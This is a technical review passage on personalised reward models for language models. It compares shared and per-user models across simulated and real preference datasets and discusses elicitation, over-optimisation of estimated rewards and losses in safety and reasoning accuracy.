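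A fixed questionnaire may contain nothing that a user likes. For one DnD character, an aggressive barbarian, even the actions GPT-4o had selected as his favourites scored only 2.9 out of 5 for how well they suited him, compared with an average of 3.5 across all characters. His choices still indicated which features he valued. When Thonet and colleagues used the fitted weights to train a model to write new actions for him, they scored 3.3.

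### What a sentence can convey

A choice between two responses doesn't show which of their differences mattered. A user who writes "I prefer formal answers" identifies the relevant feature, and a system that can recognise formality can apply that statement to every pair. In a linear model, the statement provides evidence about a single weight, while a comparison provides evidence only about a sum involving several weights, w · d. Someone with 13 separate likes and dislikes could list them all in a short paragraph, but revealing them through comparisons would take at least 13 answers.

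In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues measured the value of text in product recommendation, using three datasets from Amazon and three from the book site Goodreads. They compared collaborative filtering, which they tuned heavily and trained on growing numbers of user-product interactions, with GPT-5, which received product descriptions and the user's past reviews but no training for the task. They scored each system on how near the top of a list of ten it placed the products that suited the user.

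Collaborative filtering needed around one million interactions to match GPT-5, though the number ranged from 0.8 to 10 million on the Amazon datasets and from 0.3 to 1 million on Goodreads. Combining text and interactions worked better than either alone.

To find out why text was so informative, Cruz and colleagues used language models to convert it into thousands of product characteristics and each user's stated preferences about them. These features predicted choices as well as the original text did. This fits the idea that a review mentions characteristics shared by many products, while a purchase records a decision about only one.

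The million interactions came from all users together, so the result does not mean that one person's description replaces a million of that person's clicks. GPT-5's pretraining data may well have included discussions of many of the same books, whereas collaborative filtering had to learn which products were similar from the interactions alone. Reviews of past purchases also reveal what the person bought, so the text included some choices as well as opinions. Products also differ from a language model's responses, because many people buy the same book, whereas each response is usually new.

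The dataset from *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* allows a more direct comparison, because the same people described their tastes and rated individual items. With little data per user, language models given only the descriptions recommended items about as well as collaborative filtering based on the ratings.

Text adds less where a company already has plenty of behavioural data. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes a Spotify system that writes taste profiles for millions of listeners, mostly from what they have played. Adding these to Spotify's existing numerical profiles improved one standard measure of ranking quality by 0.6% for predicting future tracks, and another by 2.2% for search results.

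### When people describe their tastes badly

Many people find it hard to say what they want, which Thonet and colleagues give as a reason to use a questionnaire instead of asking users to write instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues tested written instructions against comparisons between responses, using PRISM, whose participants had each described their ideal assistant. Responses based on those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Responses based on five comparisons won 76.7% of the time, and ten comparisons raised this to 80.2%. But a language model playing the participants both supplied the comparisons and judged the results, so the test favoured the method that had learned from that model's choices. The real participants might have preferred the responses based on their instructions.

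Even an accurate description of someone's tastes can be too vague. Xu and colleagues simulated diners who varied in how much they liked spicy and vegetarian food. They prompted a language model with a sentence describing each diner's true tastes, and its responses did 4.4 percentage points worse than those from VISTA, a method that relied on the diner's choices. When the prompt also gave the exact strength of each taste as a number, the two methods did equally well. People seldom know such numbers, but their choices can reveal them, so a few comparisons remain useful after someone has described their tastes.

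Language models may also misread a clear statement. Damianou reports that Spotify's profiles respond well when listeners say what they want more of, but have trouble with negation and short-term changes in taste.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Someone may say yes to "concise answers" and no to "answers that leave out detail", although the same response could fit both descriptions. Comparisons avoid this problem because the user sees the actual responses, but the choice can still depend on which response comes first. A developer can ask again with the wording or the order reversed, but this requires another question.

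### When the assumed model is wrong

All these methods work backwards from what people do or say to what they want. Kleinberg et al. (2023) call this an inversion problem, because the data record behaviour while the goal depends on a mental state that nobody measures directly. The inference depends on an assumed link between behaviour and mental state, and adaptive selection uses the same assumption to decide what to ask. If the assumption is wrong, the system may therefore not ask the question that would reveal the error.

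Suppose the earlier users in the example of tone and length had included only people who like short, formal answers and people who like long, casual ones, in equal numbers. After a new user picked the formal response twice, the system would assign a 99% probability to their wanting short answers. A user who likes long, formal answers would therefore receive short ones, and the system would not ask about length.

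The adaptive test in the study by Xu and colleagues had a similar problem. It described each respondent by their position on a single trait, although respondents differed in several, and chose the questions that would measure that trait most precisely. On the World Values Survey, it was precise enough by its usual standard to stop after an average of 6.7 questions, but by then it had achieved only 31.2% of the possible gain in accuracy.

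As a safeguard, developers can include a few random comparisons among the selected ones. If a model's predictions have 99% confidence but only 70% are correct on the random comparisons, the developer knows that the model is missing something. These comparisons use up some of the user's patience, but they can reveal a taste that the selected ones would never have covered.

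## When does a personalised reward model beat the shared one in practice?

A personalised reward model beats a shared one when its users often disagree, answer consistently and have each supplied many comparisons. Simulated users usually meet these conditions, and in one test with simulated users a personalised model was 37 percentage points more accurate than a shared one. With real people, the gain has usually been a few points, and the shared model has sometimes been more accurate. More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better answers, because a system that searches for high-scoring responses tends to find the ones its reward model overrates.

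### The room for personalisation

Personalisation can help only where the shared model's predictions fail and the person's own choices are predictable. Dong and colleagues call the size of this opportunity the room for personalisation:

room = (highest accuracy the person's consistency allows) − (accuracy of the shared model).

Consistency sets a ceiling because no model can reliably predict a choice that the person makes differently each time. Suppose someone favours one response in a pair with probability p. The best prediction is always the favoured response, which is right with probability p. If the person judges the pair twice, the two answers agree with probability c = p² + (1 − p)², so

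p = ½ · (1 + √(2c − 1)).

A person who repeats 90% of their choices therefore has a ceiling of 94.7% if they are equally firm about every pair. If they are firmer about some pairs than others, the ceiling is lower, but never below 90%. For someone who repeats 80% of their choices, the ceiling is between 80% and 88.7%.

Dong and colleagues doubt that people's consistency exceeds 90%. It tends to fall when people have no strong views on a subject or when the two responses are nearly the same. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which compares how different demographic groups judge chatbots, 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of judgements about the overall winner. If the people who declared ties had been forced to choose, many of their choices would have been nearly random, and no reward model can predict random choices.

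A perfect shared model would always predict the majority's choice. Dong and colleagues measured how well such a model would do by comparing the majority vote on each pair with each user's own choice.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | Majority vote matches each user | Ceiling from consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% | 100% |
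| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% | 100% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% | Unknown |

The TL;DR annotators are the only real people in the table. They agree with the majority partly because each annotator's own vote counts towards it. Five people voting at random would each match the majority 69% of the time.

Even so, the majority vote did much better than the trained shared model, which predicted only 64% of the TL;DR annotators' choices. If these annotators repeat 90% of their choices, a personalised model could gain at most 26 to 31 points over the shared one. But a better shared model could gain about 20 of those points by learning what the majority prefers, so only the other 6 to 11 require knowledge of the individual.

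Personalisation can improve accuracy much more on the simulated datasets. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so a personalised model could reach 100% accuracy. One PersonalLLM user agrees with the majority on only a third of pairs, and on P-SOUPS the majority vote predicts any user's choices little better than chance.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) looked for disagreement by ranking chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users. The correlation between individual and overall rankings averaged only 0.04, although it was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess. The low figure may exaggerate how much people differ, because a ranking built from one person's votes is noisy and could correlate poorly with the overall ranking even if everyone had the same tastes.

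### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting users' choices, most of them built on the language model LLaMA-2 7B. Two of them ignore the user: an off-the-shelf reward model left unchanged, and a shared model trained on everyone's comparisons. A third trains a separate model for each user. The others share information between users:

- a model that reads a user label placed before the prompt
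- a user-embedding model, which learns a list of numbers for each user alongside a generic list for everybody
- variational preference learning (VPL)
- group preference optimisation
- a language model whose prompt contains the user's three most relevant past comparisons

The table shows the accuracy of the most informative four. The sample sizes are probably totals across users, because P-SOUPS contains only about 53,000 comparisons. The figures in brackets are the sample sizes divided by the number of users.

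| Dataset | Comparisons (per user) | Off-the-shelf | Shared | Separate | User-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 (170) | 51% | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 10,000 (1,700) | 51% | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 50,000 (8,300) | 51% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 (125) | 62% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 10,000 (1,250) | 62% | 73% | 81% | 82% |
| PersonalLLM | 100,000 (12,500) | 62% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
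| Reddit TL;DR | 1,000 (200) | 65% | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 10,000 (2,000) | 65% | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 35,000 (7,000) | 65% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

More data never helped the shared model on P-SOUPS, because the users' opposing preferences cancelled out. Separate models reached 74% with about 170 comparisons per user, far fewer than the thousands that the theory suggested for a reward with many unknown weights. This is presumably because each P-SOUPS user has simple and consistent tastes.

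The user-embedding model was up to six points more accurate than separate models with the most data, but 19 points less accurate on P-SOUPS with the least. These datasets have only five to eight users, so learning from other users' comparisons does little to reduce the data needed for each one. The model also has to learn to separate common tastes from individual ones, and 1,000 comparisons were evidently too few for that on P-SOUPS.

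On TL;DR, the off-the-shelf model beat both the shared and the separate models at every sample size. The user-embedding model overtook it only at about 2,000 comparisons per annotator and was three points ahead at 7,000. A developer with a few hundred comparisons from each annotator would have done better using the off-the-shelf model unchanged.

The remaining methods did worse. Putting past comparisons in the prompt gave results close to chance on all three datasets, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model. VPL scored at most 62% on P-SOUPS, and group preference optimisation and the model with user labels stayed at about 50%. A personalised method can therefore fail even when users are perfectly consistent and strongly disagree with each other.

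### Who gains within a population

Average accuracy can hide large differences between users. Dong and colleagues also reported results for each of the eight PersonalLLM users, including the one who usually disagrees with the majority.

| Method | Range for the other seven users | User who usually disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 58% to 86% | 35% |
| VPL | 58% to 86% | 35% |
| User-embedding | 83% to 95% | 57% |
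| Separate | 73% to 89% | 71% |
| Group preference optimisation | 46% to 84% | 81% |

The shared model was less accurate than chance for the user with unusual tastes. The user-embedding model had the highest average accuracy, but it was much less accurate for this user than a separate model. For two users whom the shared model already predicted well, at 82%, separate models were less accurate, at 80% and 77%.

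VPL's accuracy was identical to the shared model's for all eight users. We would expect this if VPL's user codes had collapsed, the problem Kim and Kim later identified.

*PAFO* (2026) found the same weakness more generally in personalised reward models, which were systematically less accurate for users with rare preference patterns. A model given information about the user can represent unusual tastes, but common tastes still dominate its training. The paper proposes training a specialised reward model for each group of users, then teaching a single personalised model to reproduce the score differences those models assign.

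### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new users only on PersonalLLM. They compared group preference optimisation with two simple alternatives. One gives the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user, and the other fine-tunes the shared model on the new user's comparisons.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
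|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar user's model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group preference optimisation | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Group preference optimisation needed about 100 comparisons to match a separate model trained on the full dataset, which scored 85%. Fine-tuning the shared model made it slightly worse, even with 300 comparisons.

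The result may not carry over to other populations. PersonalLLM can generate new users by blending the reward models behind its existing ones, so the new users are easy to model after training on the originals. On TL;DR, group preference optimisation scored only 59% even for annotators in its training data, six points below the off-the-shelf model.

### When the shared model wins

PRISM is a harder test, and in the studies described earlier, personalised models gained only a point or two on it, or nothing. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that the shared model beat every personalised method they tried.

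The PRISM experiment used 1,232 participants for training, with an average of 22 comparisons each, and 139 others for testing, with an average of 14.5 each. Some of the test participants' comparisons were set aside to measure accuracy. The TL;DR experiment used 10 training users with about 2,100 comparisons each and 31 new users with 100 each.

| Method | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 73.7% | 77.9% |
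| PAL | 87.0% | 70.7% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| Small separate network for each user | 76.8% | 52.8% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| Reward factorisation | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The shared model's 3.6-point lead over reward factorisation on PRISM could be due to chance, since the reported variation is about 3.6 points for the shared model and 2.2 for reward factorisation. The shared model's score is also unusually high compared with the other PRISM studies, where shared models scored between about 60% and 64%. This suggests that this version of the test contained easier pairs.

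The way the shared model computes its score affected accuracy more than personalisation did. The version in the table uses the last token of the response. When Rezk and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens instead, accuracy on PRISM fell to 62.1%, below four of the personalised methods in the table. A study that compares a new personalised method with a poorly designed shared model can therefore report a gain unrelated to personal taste.

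The strong results for personalisation on TL;DR may not reflect the annotators' real choices. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version of the dataset as binary and stylistic. This sounds like the version Chen and colleagues used to test PAL, in which a rule based on length replaces the original choices.

Ma and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for personalised models on Personalized RewardBench, where the better response is the one that meets a particular user's criteria. They trained several reward models on Chatbot Arena data. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 69% to 71% across three subject areas, compared with 68% to 70% for SynthesizeMe, 63% to 65% for group preference optimisation, 57% to 62% for PAL and 54% to 57% for VPL. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, some personalised methods beat the Bradley-Terry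 model, but only because its accuracy had fallen to 58% to 61%. InternLM2 7B, an off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the user, did better than all of them in two of the three areas.

Each user contributes only one question to this benchmark, so it doesn't test learning from a user's comparisons. Ma and colleagues had to adapt the personalised methods to work from written background instead. Adding this background helped the 8-billion-parameter models in 12 of 15 cases, but lowered the accuracy of the best 3-billion-parameter model.

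The criteria come from real users, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, and the users never chose between them. Annotators rated the preferred responses much higher than the others on the personal criteria (about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 1.5) and somewhat higher on general helpfulness (about 4.9 compared with 4.4). A shared model can therefore get some pairs right by scoring general quality. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as the frequency of common function words, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

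### Why simulated users flatter personalised models

The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM have the kind of tastes that a low-rank model assumes, so a model with enough features can represent those tastes almost perfectly. A real person may care about something the features don't capture.

Perfect consistency not only speeds up learning but also increases the measured benefit of what the model has learned. Suppose a model identifies a person's underlying preference in a share q of pairs, and the person's answers match that preference with probability p. The measured accuracy is then

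q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p).

When a personalised model learns the same amount about two users, its measured accuracy rises less for the user whose answers are less reliable. If personalisation raises q from 70% to 90%, measured accuracy rises by 20 points for a perfectly consistent user. It rises by 16 points, from 66% to 82%, for a user whose answers are 90% reliable, and by 10 points, from 60% to 70%, for one whose answers are 75% reliable.

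Researchers also tend to simulate users who disagree strongly. At least 30% of users dissent on 98% of P-SOUPS pairs, compared with 27% of TL;DR pairs. VPL and P-TTT likewise made their largest gains on UltraFeedback variants with only two or four types of user.

Simulated users are still useful for finding out what a method cannot do. Dong and colleagues defend them as a way to see how different kinds of disagreement affect each method. A method that stays at chance on P-SOUPS, where every user has simple tastes and never makes a mistake, is unlikely to do well with real people who disagree as much.

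### From better predictions to better answers

Most studies measure whether a reward model can predict choices between existing responses. A deployed system has to produce new ones. Rezk and colleagues argue that training a separate language model for every user would cost too much, so they tested reward-guided decoding, which steers one language model while it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

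log π(v | x, y) + λ · r(x, y, v, u).

Here π is the language model's probability for the token, y is the text written so far, r is the reward model's score for user u, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

To check whether this combined score still reflected users' tastes, the researchers measured its policy accuracy, which is how often it was higher for the response the user had preferred. With the largest language model in the TL;DR test, LoRe had a policy accuracy of 81.0%, close to its ordinary accuracy of 82.6%. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 55.1% for the small separate networks and from 73.7% to 60.3% for the shared model. The language model scored 64.6% without any reward model, so only LoRe improved on it. PAL, which had the highest ordinary accuracy, could not be used for this kind of decoding.

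A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to which method to use. On TL;DR, its rank correlation with policy accuracy (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. For two methods picked at random, the one with the more accurate reward model would therefore also have the higher policy accuracy between 54% and 66% of the time. A likely reason is that reward models are trained on complete responses, while this kind of decoding uses them to score unfinished ones.

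Rezk and colleagues then built Pref-LaMP, a dataset in which researchers' own paper titles serve as the right answers. Each system wrote a title for an abstract and was scored on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the author's title on a scale from 0 to 100. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of the author's preferences in the prompt worked better than any reward-guided method. With 7 billion parameters, retrieving relevant examples gave a lead of about three points.

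Writing titles is a narrow task, and the rejected titles came from papers on similar subjects, so a reward model could often identify the right title by topic rather than style. This may partly explain why higher accuracy did not lead to better titles.

A personalised reward model may add little if the language model already has information about the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) put each user's profile in the prompt, generated 64 responses and compared ways of choosing among them. A ranking model that needed no preference labels from the user did as well as the best personalised reward model, VPL, on three datasets. The paper's explanation is that all 64 responses were already personalised, so the remaining task was to find the one closest to what the user would have written.

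There is also evidence that personalised rewards can improve a language model. *P-GenRM* (2026) used a personalised reward model and two training methods to train 8-billion-parameter language models on Chatbot Arena data. Both scored higher than models with 70 billion parameters. The lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals were 3.30 and 3.33, above the larger models' upper ends of 3.17 and 3.23. These intervals reflect variation between five evaluation runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with different users.

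Automated judges make all such results harder to interpret. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Strong language models used as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did no better. Trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which is unsurprising when they are judging answers meant for somebody else. Few studies ask the users themselves, who would be the best judges.

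### Optimising against a reward estimated from few answers

Even a fairly accurate reward model becomes less trustworthy when a system uses it to search for the highest-scoring response. That response may score highly because the user would like it or because the model overrates it. The more responses the system considers, the more likely it is to find one that the model greatly overrates.

The running example shows how much this matters with few answers. Suppose a system generates 16 responses and returns the one with the highest score. A response's true reward for the user is s + d, where s is the population's average reward and d is the user's deviation from it. Across responses, s has a standard deviation of 1 and d has one of 0.5. The personalised model's estimate also contains an error with variance 5/n after n answers, as in the earlier model with five known features. If all these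 quantities are independent and normally distributed, the chosen response has an average estimated reward of

1.77 · √(1.25 + 5/n)

and an average true reward of

1.77 · 1.25 / √(1.25 + 5/n).

The 1.77 is how many standard deviations the highest of 16 normal draws lies above the mean, on average.

| Model used to choose | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 1.77 | 1.77 |
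| Personalised, 5 answers | 2.65 | 1.47 |
| Personalised, 10 answers | 2.34 | 1.67 |
| Personalised, 20 answers | 2.16 | 1.80 |
| Personalised, 60 answers | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Personalised, no error | 1.97 | 1.97 |

When the personalised model has the least data, the responses it picks have the highest estimated reward but the lowest true reward. It starts to pick better responses than the shared model after 16 answers, slightly before its scores become more accurate than the shared model's at 20. Choosing from 100 responses instead of 16 would increase every reward figure by 42%, so after five answers the gap between the estimated and the true reward would grow from 1.18 to 1.67.

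More searching still raises the true reward in this example, because the errors are no larger for unusual responses than for ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can push a language model towards kinds of response that the user's comparisons never covered, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Developers usually limit this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original version.

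Ma and colleagues tested what happens without that penalty. They used six shared reward models to improve a small language model and measured how well its answers met individual users' criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.14. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, all six raised the average, to between 0.18 and 0.23. Results varied much more with reinforcement learning, where the best reward model raised the average to 0.33 but two others lowered it to 0.08 and 0.09.

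A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was again a poor predictor of the quality of the final answers. The least accurate of the six models, which was right 49% to 59% of the time, produced the second-best results with both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

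An accurate reward can also be hard to optimise, because a reward model may rank every pair correctly but give nearly the same score to everything the system currently produces. Suppose a system produces two responses equally often, and their scores differ by Δ. The basic training signal favouring the better one is proportional to Δ, so a difference of 0.01 gives a hundredth of the signal of a difference of 1, although pairwise accuracy is 100% in both cases.

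In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) argue that personalised reward models could create a new group of underserved users, whose reward models are accurate but hard to train against. They studied simulated robots and scripted users who preferred particular speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Each user had a separate reward model, and some of these models were much easier to optimise than others from the same starting point.

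CurriPO trains the robot for easier users first, then builds on that training for harder ones. It trains the robot for one user, saves the result and tests every saved version against all the users' reward models. It then picks the worst-served user among those for whom some version already works tolerably well, and continues training from the version that suits that user best. At the end, each user gets the saved version that their own reward model scores highest.

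Compared with training for each user from the same starting point, CurriPO raised average satisfaction from 0.34 to 0.51 on the simplest task and from 0.18 to 0.33 on one of the harder ones, with 12 users and error-free feedback. It also took 1.1 hours instead of 2.6. Much of the improvement went to users whom that training had served badly. Kim and Choi did not test language models, where the starting model is already competent at most tasks and the problem may be smaller.

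### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on personal preferences can make it worse at judging responses in general. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already recognised safe and correct answers well, then fine-tuned it on each dataset. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
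|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off-the-shelf | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | Shared | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | Shared | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate | 88% | 83% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Shared | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Separate | 93% | 84% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a personalisation tax and put them at up to 20%. However, the shared model lost more than the separate models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, the shared model's accuracy fell by 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, compared with 10 and 7 for the separate models, and it learned nothing about the users. This suggests that the losses come from fine-tuning on narrow or contradictory preferences, whether or not the model is personalised.

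The losses from personalisation matter most where its potential gains are largest. On TL;DR, separate models kept their general abilities but predicted the annotators' choices no better than the off-the-shelf model. On P-SOUPS, they gained 15 points in predicting users' choices but lost 10 points on safety. A developer who measures only how well a model predicts preferences would miss the drop in safety.

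### Why the studies disagree

Kang notes that some studies favour personalised models while others favour shared ones, and tries to explain this by the diversity of users' tastes. Differences in the amount of data and in how realistic the users are explain at least as much of the conflict.

| Study and dataset | Source of the choices | Comparisons per user | Shared model | Best personalised model |
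|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | Simulated | About 8,300 | 49% | 86% |
| Dong and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated | About 12,500 | 74% | 88% |
| Dong and colleagues, TL;DR | Real people | About 7,000 | 64% | 68% |
| Rezk and colleagues, TL;DR | Probably a rule | At most 100 | 74% | 87% |
| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | Real people | About 14 | 78% | 74% |

The effect of disagreement is clearest in the two simulated datasets. Both have perfectly consistent users with thousands of comparisons each, but personalisation gained 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, where users agree more.

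The two TL;DR results show that the gain from personalisation depends on how realistic the users' preferences are. Both studies used the same collection of summaries, but personalisation gained 13 points for new users with at most 100 comparisons each and only four for annotators with about 7,000. The group with far less data gained more, so data per user cannot explain the difference. The natural explanation is that the new users' preferences followed a simple stylistic rule, which takes few answers to learn, while the annotators' real choices followed a common standard and left little room for individual taste.

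Data per user probably explains some of the difference between TL;DR and PRISM. Fourteen comparisons are too few to fit even a five-feature model well, and PRISM participants discussed many subjects instead of judging one kind of summary. But the artificial preference that Eldagla and colleagues added to PRISM was easy to detect, so a lack of data is not the whole explanation. Participants' own tastes may be weaker or more complicated, or people may express them less consistently. It is not possible to tell which from PRISM, because the same person seldom judges the same pair twice.
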